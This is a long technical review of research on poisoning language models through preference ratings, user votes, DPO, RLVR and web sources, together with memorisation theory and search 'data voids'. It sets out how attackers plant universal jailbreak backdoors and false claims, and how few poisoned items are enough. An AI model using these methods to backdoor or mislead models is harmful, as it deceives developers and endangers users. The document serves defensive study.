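People who rate a model's answers have less control over it than people who write its training text, because raters can only mark the better of the answers it wrote or give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Dishonest ratings can still implant backdoors and false claims, but they seem to change how a model ranks answers more easily than what it writes.

### A rater who prefers harmful answers

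Much of the later research on poisoned ratings builds on an attack that Rando and Tramèr describe in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). The attacker is one of the raters a developer hires to make a model safer. These raters write harmful requests, read two answers to each from a model without safety training, and mark the less harmful one. The attacker adds a trigger to each request and marks the more harmful answer instead. The goal is a universal backdoor, which makes the finished chat model obey any harmful request that contains the trigger, even on subjects absent from the poisoned data.

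Rando and Tramèr simulated this attacker with a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 such comparisons. In a random subset, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels of the two answers. They then trained reward models and chat models based on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

Two assumptions favour the attacker: that nobody checks the ratings, and that the developer reuses the raters' prompts during reinforcement learning. Without that reuse, the trigger would never appear in the last stage of training. Both match the procedure Anthropic published for this dataset.

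### How 212 comparisons mislead a reward model

Let $d$ be the reward model's score for the answer marked better, minus its score for the other answer. Training minimises the loss

$$L(d) = -\ln\sigma(d), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The loss is small when the reward model agrees confidently with the rater. Each comparison pushes $d$ up with strength $1-\sigma(d)$, which is the size of the loss's slope. Suppose the reward model scores the harmless answer two points above the harmful one. An honest label then pushes with a strength of only 0.12, because the model has nearly learned it. A dishonest label pushes in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as hard.

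Only the poisoned prompts contain the trigger, so the reward model can fit all the labels by reversing its preference whenever the trigger appears. If the honest comparisons involved the same kind of prompt, they would soon counteract the poisoned ones. The table shows how often the reward models still scored the harmless answer higher on triggered test prompts.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy, 13 billion parameters |
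|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

If a reward model with 73% accuracy reversed every preference, its accuracy would fall to about 27%. With 212 poisoned comparisons, the smaller model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell about two thirds of the way to that level, and with 2,130 it fell almost all the way. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger never fell below 74%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

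### Why the chat model needed ten times as much poison

In the last stage, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chat model $\pi$ to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the reward model's average score for the chat model's answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the model's starting point $\pi_0$. Rando and Tramèr also added a term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.

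They tested each chat model on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers were. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%.

The threshold is higher partly because the attacker can't choose or rate answers at this stage. For the backdoor to develop, the chat model must write a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, and the reward model must then score that answer highly. More poison strengthens the reward model's reversed preferences and puts more triggered prompts into the reinforcement learning data. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates wrong labels well because honest raters often disagree with each other.

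Once the backdoor appeared, reinforcement learning made it universal. Models trained only to imitate the poisoned data did not obey triggered requests on new subjects.

A narrower backdoor needed less poison. When all the poisoned prompts were about murder, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough to make the chat model answer triggered requests about murder, but the effect barely extended to other subjects.

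### Whether the rate or the count set the threshold

Rando and Tramèr suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training. Their main experiments can't show this, because the dataset always had about 42,500 comparisons, so a 5% rate always meant about 2,130 poisoned items. In a dataset of a million comparisons, an attacker would have to supply 50,000 poisoned ones if the required rate stayed at 5%, but only 2,130 (about 0.2%) if the required number stayed the same.

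Their evidence is one experiment at a rate of 3%, in which the chat model went through the prompts twice instead of once. The backdoor now appeared, but it was weaker than after a single pass at 5%, even though the model had processed more triggered prompts (about 2,550, compared with 2,130).

Other differences could explain this. The two passes covered only 1,280 distinct poisoned prompts, and repeating a prompt may have less effect than adding a new one. The reward model in the 3% run was also less thoroughly reversed, with an accuracy of 38.2% on triggered prompts instead of 28.2%. The second pass extended only the reinforcement learning, so it did not reverse the reward model any further. The 3% run had both a lower share of poisoned data and fewer distinct poisoned items, so either could explain its weaker backdoor. A test to separate the two would keep the 2,130 poisoned comparisons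 and add more honest ones.

The result of such a test might depend on how the developer selects prompts for reinforcement learning. If the chat model goes through every prompt once, adding honest prompts doesn't change how many triggered ones it sees. If the developer always draws 10,000 prompts from the pool, that number depends on the triggered prompts' share of the pool, so it falls as honest prompts are added.

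### Votes from ordinary users

An ordinary user has even less control than a hired rater, but companies sometimes train on users' votes, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLM Hypnosis* whether one user, with only prompts and votes, could plant a false claim in the model that everyone uses.

Users can vote only on answers the model writes, so the attacker must first get the model to write the false claim. An upvote would change little if the model always wrote it, so the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then upvotes the false statement when it appears and downvotes the true one. Three models tested with such prompts wrote the false statement in 43% to 68% of attempts.

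The researchers simulated these votes instead of attacking a live service. They mixed them with ordinary preference data and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their main training method was Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, its loss is

$$1-\sigma\!\left(f\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-z_0\right]\right)$$

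where $f$ is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point. Training on an upvote makes the answer more probable, and training on a downvote makes it less probable.

In the first experiment, the false claim was that an invented animal existed. The training set had 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The researchers then tested the model on questions with two possible answers, without any of the attacker's instructions. The model chose the false answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it. The rate rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included a question about the animal. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%.

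The next experiments used fake financial news and insecure programming habits.

| Planted behaviour | Test | Attacker's votes | Other rated answers | Rate of planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | two options | 200 | 1,800 | 51% to 65% |
| Fake financial news | two options | 200 | 1,800 | 80.7% |
| Fake financial news | two options | 100 | 10,000 | 73% |
| Insecure code | two options | 200 | 1,800 | 53% |
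| Insecure code | open-ended | 200 | 1,800 | 60% |
| Invented animal or fake news | open-ended | up to 2,000 | 3,000 | little or no change |
| Invented animal or fake news | open-ended | 5,000 | 5,000 | 16% |

Unlike Rando and Tramèr, Hillel and colleagues varied both the number of poisoned items and the amount of clean data. In the fake-news experiments, they found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned items. Without any poisoned votes, the model chose the fake news 34% of the time. One person could easily cast a hundred votes, and that many poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate to 73%, an increase of 39 percentage points. The attacker supplied about 1% of the data, so a proportional influence bound would have allowed an increase of about one point.

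Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, and that ordinary votes on other subjects cancel little of the effect because they push it in unrelated directions. Their clean data came from a general collection of prompts and answers, so the experiment does not show how many honest votes on the same news story would undo the attack. Such votes would probably be common on a popular topic.

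The open-ended results also make the attack look much weaker. Random guessing between two options would pick the false one half the time, so 51% for the invented animal means that the model's choices had become close to chance. When the model had to describe the animal or the news in its own words, it mostly answered as before, even with 40% of the data poisoned. Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily strengthen an existing habit than teach the model a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

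### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the PPO objective above, which is highest when the model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Taking logarithms for two answers $A$ and $B$ and subtracting gives

$$r(x,A)-r(x,B)=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_0(A\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_0(B\mid x)}\right]$$

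DPO replaces $d$ in the reward model's loss with the right-hand side. The model's own probabilities then act as its reward scores, and training raises the probability of the answer marked better, relative to that of the other answer.

DPO removes the stage in which Rando and Tramèr's attack lost most of its strength, so it should need about as little poison as their reward model did. As expected, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, implanted backdoors through DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data, compared with at least 4% for methods based on PPO. They state both thresholds as shares of the data, which leaves open what role the number of poisoned examples plays.

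In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller difference between DPO and PPO. They poisoned 1% or 10% of the same Anthropic dataset to make models give harmful answers to violent requests. At 1%, or about 425 comparisons, a fixed trigger worked on 67.5% of such requests in a 2-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, and on 62.5% in one trained with PPO. At 10%, the rates were 68.0% and 70.1%. The researchers varied the poisoned share but kept the dataset the same size.

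The PPO result at 1% is surprising because Rando and Tramèr's universal backdoor needed 5%. But Dutta and colleagues targeted only violent requests, and narrow backdoors need less poison. They also used smaller models and counted harmful answers with an AI judge, whereas Rando and Tramèr compared average reward-model scores. The 5% threshold so far seems to apply to one behaviour and one way of measuring it, not to PPO in general.

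The effect of poisoning also depends heavily on the model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models to mention a chosen company, politician or political issue after a trigger, with 3% of the comparisons poisoned. Averaged over four such targets, the rate of mentions rose by 81.9 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B but by only 0.7 points in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were not consistently safer. The increase fell from 66.9 points in Llama 2 7B to 12.0 in Llama 2 13B, but it grew from 31.0 to 78.3 between similar sizes of Qwen 2.5. All these models were trained on the same proportion of poisoned comparisons, so neither the proportion nor the count alone could have predicted the results.

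Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data and reported a log-linear relationship between it and the attack's effect. They did not vary the amount of clean data separately, so the number of poisoned examples would fit the results equally well.

### Preferences that do not reach the output

A model can learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly and still rarely act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies attackers who offer developers poisoned fine-tuning data that also raise benchmark scores. An appendix tests DPO with 10% of the comparisons poisoned in an attempt to make a model express a negative opinion of AI whenever a prompt is about AI.

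| Model | Prefers the poisoned answer in training pairs, before and after DPO | Expresses the negative opinion on new prompts, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 6.5% and 98.7% | 1% and 30% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.3% and 99.6% | 1% and 7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the reason is DPO's focus on relative preference. Suppose a model gives the poisoned answer a probability of one in a million and the harmless answer one in a billion. The poisoned answer is a thousand times more likely, which satisfies DPO, but the model will nearly always write something else. Fine-tuning on demonstrations directly raises the probability of the poisoned answer. In the paper's main experiments with that method, at least 82% of triggered inputs produced the planted behaviour.

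However, Wu and colleagues measured preference on the training pairs and output on new prompts, so some of the gap between the two may exist because the models did not extend the preference to new prompts. Measuring preference on new pairs would show how much of the gap this explains. They also ran each model once, at a single poisoned share and dataset size, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data.

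Hillel and colleagues found a similar weakness when they repeated their first experiment with DPO. The rate of false answers was 11% on two-option questions, far below the 51% to 65% they had obtained with KTO, and 5% in open-ended answers. The training method therefore seems to make a large difference, although they call the effects comparable.

### What one swapped label does

Theory can help explain when honest comparisons dilute the dishonest ones. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who can swap existing labels but can't add prompts or answers. They analyse DPO for a simple model in which each answer has fixed numerical features and training adjusts only the features' weights.

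In such a model, swapping a label has the same effect on the gradient whatever the current weights are. Let $u$ be the lead that the DPO scores give to the answer marked better. Before the swap, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-\sigma(u))\nabla u$. After the swap it is $\sigma(u)\nabla u$. The difference is

$$\sigma(u)\nabla u+(1-\sigma(u))\nabla u=\nabla u$$

and in this model $\nabla u$ doesn't depend on the weights. The earlier example with a two-point lead shows the same cancellation, since 0.88 and 0.12 add up to 1.

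To make training end at a chosen set of weights, the attacker must cancel $g$, the total gradient of the clean data at those weights. Each swap changes the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so the number of swaps $K$ must satisfy

$$K\ge\frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in this bound, but it can affect $g$, the sum of the gradients of all the honest comparisons. Suppose 100 comparisons concern one topic, all with the same difference in features and all favouring the same kind of answer. To make the model indifferent, the attacker must swap about 50 of them. Adding a million comparisons that share no features with the topic doesn't change this number, but adding 900 honest comparisons of the same kind on the topic raises it to about 500. The attack therefore depends on the attacker's share of the comparisons about that topic, as in the earlier counting model, rather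 than their share of the whole dataset.

An attacker who wants to change the model's preferences on every topic has to counteract all the honest data, so the number of dishonest comparisons needed should grow with the dataset. Earlier theoretical work that Yang and colleagues cite found that this number grows linearly when attackers add new comparisons to force a model towards a chosen overall behaviour.

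Experiments on general damage poison a much larger share of the data than backdoor experiments do. *TPO* (2026), which proposes a more robust version of DPO, swaps 10% to 40% of the labels and measures average accuracy on clean comparisons. Randomly swapping even 40% of labels need not overturn a general preference. If 80% of honest labels favour one kind of answer, 56% of all labels still favour it after the swaps, because $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2=0.56$.

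Yang and colleagues also work out how much several swaps can achieve together. Let $B$ be the largest change in the gradient from any one swap, and let $\mu$ measure how similar the directions of different swaps can be, from 0 for completely unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. The combined change from $K$ swaps is at most

$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}$$

For 100 swaps, this limit is $10B$ if $\mu=0$ and $100B$ if $\mu=1$. A hundred dishonest votes for the same claim can therefore have up to ten times the effect of a hundred unrelated ones. This supports Hillel and colleagues' explanation of their result.

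The experiments in the paper test the algorithms that choose which labels to swap. In one, the algorithms correctly identified a planted set of seven swaps among 50 real comparisons. Yang and colleagues did not hold the number of swaps fixed while adding honest data, so these tests do not separate the effect of the number of swaps from the effect of their share of the data. The theory assumes fixed features, whereas a language model can learn new ones during training, such as a feature that detects a trigger. An attacker who can only swap labels cannot introduce a new trigger, because the trigger has to be in the prompts.

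### Rewards from a program instead of people

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training favours those that pass the check. RLVR uses no human ratings that an attacker could falsify, but someone still has to supply the problems.

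Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, implanted a backdoor by adding 200 poisoned problems to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000, without altering the checking program. They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding. After training on the poisoned sets, the models gave harmful answers to 60.5% to 76.3% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. After training on clean data alone, the range was 10.7% to 25.8%.

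The researchers varied the number of poisoned problems and the amount of clean data separately. The attack's success rate stayed roughly the same when the number of poisoned problems was constant, so within this range the effect depended on their number rather than their proportion. Clean data did not help the attack, unlike in the experiments where Clarke and colleagues taught a model German through number lists. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was trained on the 200 poisoned mathematics problems alone, the success rate was 73.5%, compared with 74.4% when the clean problems were included.

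Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to reinforcement learning, which they say makes models forget less than fine-tuning does. That would fit the earlier forgetting model, in which the number of poisoned samples determines whether the attack works, as long as clean training erases the backdoor slowly. But 13,000 problems is a small dataset, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones. The researchers also didn't choose the 200 problems at random. They tested candidates on other models and kept those whose results varied most between repeated attempts. Without this step, the success rate on one test fell from 59.0% to 42.6%.

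An attacker can poison a model through fine-tuning on demonstrations, RLVR or RLHF. In a comparison using 50, 100 or 200 poisoned items for each method, fine-tuning on demonstrations needed about 50 items to match what RLVR achieved with 200. RLHF was the hardest to poison and produced the weakest backdoors, because the attacker had to corrupt the reward model first, and the corrupted reward model's scores then changed the chat model too little.

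## Why accurate models depend on single examples

A developer could try to stop few-sample poisoning by limiting how much any one training example can change any of a model's answers. The limit would also apply to legitimate examples, and models learn some useful things from only one or a few of them.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from a puzzle about classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into labelled classes. Modern classifiers typically get 95% to 100% of their training examples right, even when they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. To score that high on the training data, they must fit mislabelled pictures and other unusual examples, which seems to serve no purpose.

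Feldman defines the memorisation of an example as the probability that a trained model gives the example's label, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training. If a model labels a picture correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 15% of the time when trained without it, the memorisation is 0.8. Memorisation is a form of pointwise influence, because it measures how much an example affects the model's answer to that example's own input.

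The argument assumes that data come from many subpopulations, a few of them common and a great many rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Photographs of birds, for instance, can be grouped by species, angle and background. In a sample of $n$ examples, some subpopulations therefore appear exactly once, and their only examples are called singletons. If the learner cannot infer a subpopulation's label from other data, it must rely on the singleton.

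Some singletons are worth memorising. A subpopulation that makes up about $1/n$ of all data will probably turn up again, so its label will help with new inputs. The label of a subpopulation a million times rarer is practically useless. But since both have appeared once, the learner cannot distinguish them and must memorise both labels to keep the useful one.

The theorem puts a price on ignoring singletons:

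$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{opt} + \tau_1\, \mathbb{E}[m_1], \qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p^2(1-p)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here opt is the lowest error on new data that any learning method could achieve with the same information, and $m_1$ is the number of singletons that the trained model gets wrong. A randomly chosen subpopulation has frequency $p$ and appears exactly once with probability proportional to $p(1-p)^{n-1}$. The ratio $\tau_1$ is therefore the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. A mistake on a singleton recurs whenever its subpopulation does, so it adds $\tau_1$ to the error on average.

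In one of Feldman's examples, worked through here with 1,000 training examples and two equally likely labels, half of all data come from 500 fairly rare subpopulations and half from 500,000 extremely rare ones.

| | Fairly rare | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected singletons | 184 | 500 |
| Share of new data from the singletons' subpopulations | 18.4% | 0.05% |

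The best learner gets about 34% of new inputs wrong, because it must guess the labels of subpopulations it has never seen. The 684 singletons account for another 18.4% of new inputs. A learner that also guesses on these gets half of them wrong, which raises its error to about 43%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the 184 fairly rare singletons. The learner could safely ignore the other 500 if it knew which they were.

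A more realistic case uses Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one that the model gets wrong adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error. With ten equally likely classes, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so ignoring all singletons raises the error by about $0.17\times0.47\times0.9$, or 7 percentage points. The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15%.

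### Removing memorised examples from real datasets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three labelled image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a larger and more varied set of photographs). Leaving out each example in turn would have taken millions of training runs, so they instead trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the others, each on a random 70% of the data. For each training image, they could then compare the models trained on it with those trained without it.

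They looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

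The CIFAR-100 models had memorised 18,099 training images by the same standard, so at most about one in eighteen of these had a large effect on any test image. A larger test set would reveal more useful ones, but the theory does describe such a mixture of useful and useless memorisation. On ImageNet, removing the most strongly memorised 32% of images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing equally many random images.

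Some of the dependence comes from how people collected the pictures. Pairs with influences above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were smaller, and those pairs mostly showed similar-looking subjects from different series.

### Memorising details that do not matter

A model may also have to store irrelevant details of a singleton. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden string of random bits. A training example gives the subpopulation's name and the beginning of its string, with some bits flipped by noise. The learner is then given a beginning of a different length and must predict the next bit.

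With only one example, the learner cannot determine which position will be tested or which bits are wrong, so it has to store almost all the bits. Brown and colleagues show that any learner with near-optimal accuracy must store an amount of information proportional to the size of the whole dataset, much of it noise. In a related experiment with synthetic data, simple attacks on trained classifiers recovered on average more than 97% of the singletons' bits.

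Something similar may happen when a language model learns a subject from one document. With no other sources on the subject, the model may absorb mistakes or planted details along with the facts. However, the proof assumes that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language. Real documents share grammar, common knowledge and much else that helps a model assess an unfamiliar claim.

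### What a uniform cap would cost

Capping pointwise influence also limits memorisation. Feldman applies the theorem to methods with such a cap, including the uniformly stable methods that he and Dagan studied. Suppose no example may change the probability of any answer by more than $\gamma$. In the Zipf case with ten classes, a model not trained on a singleton would guess its label correctly 10% of the time, so training on it can raise that accuracy to at most $0.1+\gamma$. The extra error is then at least about $0.17\times0.47\times(0.9-\gamma)$.

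| Largest influence allowed to one example | Minimum extra error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | none |
| 0.5 | 3.2 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 6.4 points |
| 0.0004 | 7.2 points |

The last row is the relevant one for poisoning. To guarantee that an attacker with 250 examples can shift an answer by at most 0.1, a developer must cap each example's influence at 0.1/250, or 0.0004. In this model, that cap lowers accuracy almost as much as ruling out memorisation altogether.

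A cap reduces accuracy more for small groups. In another of Feldman's calculations, a cap of 0.5 adds about 1.5 points of error for a group with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points for a similar group with 10,000. Experiments with differentially private training, which imposes a related limit, have found the same kind of disparity.

The theorem allows for some false labels. With two classes, if 10% of singletons are mislabelled, ignoring singletons still adds $0.9-0.1=0.8$ times as much error as it would if every label were correct. Memorising them therefore remains more accurate even when a fair number are poisoned.

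But accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, and an attacker can choose a mistake that does unusual harm. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of singletons are poisoned, that following a poisoned label is $c$ times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, and that honest and poisoned singletons come up equally often. Compared with guessing between two labels, memorising is worthwhile only if

$$1-q > cq$$

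If 1% of singletons are poisoned, memorising them is worthwhile as long as a poisoned answer is less than 99 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That may be true when the answer is a village's founding date, but not when it is a command that an agent runs on someone's computer.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) provides a working cap for language models, though its purpose is to prevent copying of copyrighted text. The method runs a large model alongside a small one trained only on openly licensed text. For every prompt, it keeps the output's divergence from the small model within a fixed budget. If the small model gives a name the probability $q$, writing that name with certainty uses $\ln(1/q)$ of the budget, or 6.9 when $q$ is one in a thousand. The amount is the same whether the name is a correct rare fact or a planted falsehood.

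The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the large and small models and kept the large model's factual accuracy nearly intact. This may be partly because it saves unused budget from predictable words for surprising ones. But a tight budget could suppress a correct but rare fact if the small model gives it a very low probability.

### How many mentions a language model needs

The theorem may not apply to language models, because it concerns classifiers and singletons, and language models rarely learn a fact from one mention. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, each repeated between 1 and 256 times, and trained models with about 42 million parameters. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at roughly 10 appearances to 80% at roughly 100.

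Experiments differ on how often a fact must appear in training before a model learns it. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters answered more questions about invented facts as the number of appearances rose to about 300, and the gains levelled off near 1,000. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned 8% of facts with one to ten mentions and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000. Part of the variation comes from the tests, because there may be no clear yes-or-no definition of having learned a fact, as *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out.

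Larger models seem to need fewer training examples in which two terms occur together before they represent the terms' relation linearly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer such examples than one with 1 billion, although three models are too few for a firm conclusion.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored their accuracy from 0 to 1. In the Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 0.22. Across model families, a tenfold increase in the number of publications on a topic raised it by only about 0.08. A larger model can therefore be as accurate on an obscure topic as a smaller model is on a much better-known one.

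Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, offer an explanation based on limited storage. A model with capacity $M$ reduces its average error most by storing whatever improves its predictions most per unit of space. If its error on web text falls as $M^{-a}$, the value of the last unit of space spent on web text is proportional to $M^{-(a+1)}$. A fact is worth storing only if its frequency in the training data exceeds a threshold that shrinks in the same way:

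$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{a+1}}$$

The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and experiments with invented biographies gave 1.15. Below the threshold, repetition hardly helped. A 70-million-parameter model trained on each biography about 3,000 times still recalled almost none of them.

This threshold is a share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that backdoors need a near-constant number of examples. A threshold share can also translate into a near-constant number when developers increase model size and training text together. If the text grows in proportion to model size $M$, the number of mentions needed is proportional to $M^{1-1.15}$, so a model ten times larger needs about 30% fewer mentions.

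However, the storage theory does not explain the backdoor results. For a model of fixed size, it predicts that four times as much text requires four times as many mentions, but Souly and colleagues found little change in the number of poisoned documents needed. One possible reason is that a backdoor takes up little space relative to how much it improves the model's predictions. A single rule helps throughout a long stretch of gibberish, whereas a birth date helps predict only a few tokens.

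### Counting sources instead of mentions

If a model needs dozens of mentions to learn a fact, capping the influence of a single document may reduce accuracy only slightly. The effect of capping each contributor's influence depends on who wrote those mentions. Suppose recall rises evenly with the logarithm of the number of mentions, from 20% at 10 to 80% at 100, roughly as Lu and Zhang found. Fifty mentions then give a recall of 62%. The table shows how much of that recall is lost when one source withdraws.

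| Who wrote the 50 mentions | Recall lost if one source withdraws |
|---|---|
| 50 sources, one mention each | 0.5 percentage points |
| 5 sources, ten mentions each | 5.8 points |
| 1 source, all 50 mentions | 62 points |

A cap of 0.01 per contributor would not affect the first fact but would nearly erase the third. It would apply equally to an attacker's 50 planted pages and a local historian's 50 honest ones. Repetition therefore resolves the objection to a cap only when the mentions come from independent sources. As models grow and need fewer mentions to learn a fact, they can also learn more from a single source, whether helpful or harmful.

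Brown and colleagues note that more data would eliminate singletons if the number of subpopulations stayed fixed, and Feldman shows that ignoring singletons barely increases error when few subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$. On the web, however, a larger corpus also brings in new topics. One-off facts may also be valuable to language models. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that such facts are positively associated with scientific discovery, though this does not prove causation.

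In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that the theory groups valid but unusual examples with errors, and warn that methods meant to suppress errors also discard the valid ones. The theorem shows only that a learner cannot separate valid unusual examples from errors by how often they appear. A developer may have other evidence, such as the publisher's record or an independent source that confirms the claim.

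Developers could also require corroboration only where a mistake would be dangerous. A model might learn a village's founding date from one page, but need several independent sources before it recommends a medicine or runs an unfamiliar command. If such cases made up 5% of the singletons in the Zipf example and were otherwise typical, ignoring those singletons would lower accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points instead of 7. But developers would have to recognise dangerous subjects in advance, and Hillel and colleagues' fake financial news shows that a false fact can be harmful even when the model does nothing suspicious.

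With retrieval, a model can look up rare facts in a collection of documents when it receives a question, instead of storing them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this works for less popular facts that models fail to recall from training. A developer could then limit the influence of single examples during training and still give users access to rare facts. The answer would still depend on one page, but users could see which page it was, and the developer could remove a bad one without retraining the model.

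## Topics that few sources cover

A chatbot that looks up rare facts still depends on whoever wrote the pages it finds. Search engines had this weakness first. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gave the name "data voids" to search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

One of Golebiewski and boyd's examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 inhabitants. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page consisted mostly of pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town. Golebiewski and boyd argue that anyone could reach that first page with a new website and a little search engine optimisation. Later pages matter little, because fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to a second page.

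A later version of the report by Golebiewski and boyd lists five kinds of data void. They form around breaking news, terms that manipulators invent and promote, terms that publishers have stopped using, terms that only one political camp uses, and offensive queries that few reputable pages address.

Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, is a documented case of the breaking-news kind. Hardly anyone had searched for it before November 2017, when a gunman attacked a church there. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had falsely linked the town and the gunman's name to "Antifa", a label for militant anti-fascists, and the association appeared in search results and suggested queries. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut off the attribution.

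The manipulators had written a negligible share of the web. A search engine compares only the pages that match a query, so billions of other pages did not dilute theirs, much as unrelated documents drop out of the counting model $k/(k+m)$. But search engines also rank pages, and the link spread further after a news organisation repeated it. The case therefore shows that a small publisher can succeed where it has few competitors, but not that its influence equals its share of the topic.

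A claim planted on a web page can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. The first is data poisoning, in which a developer trains the model on the page. This changes the model's parameters, so the claim remains after the page disappears. The second is web search, in which the chatbot finds the page when someone asks a question. The claim can then appear in an answer the day it goes online, without any change to the model. Most reported incidents with chatbots probably belong to the second kind.

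### The Pravda network

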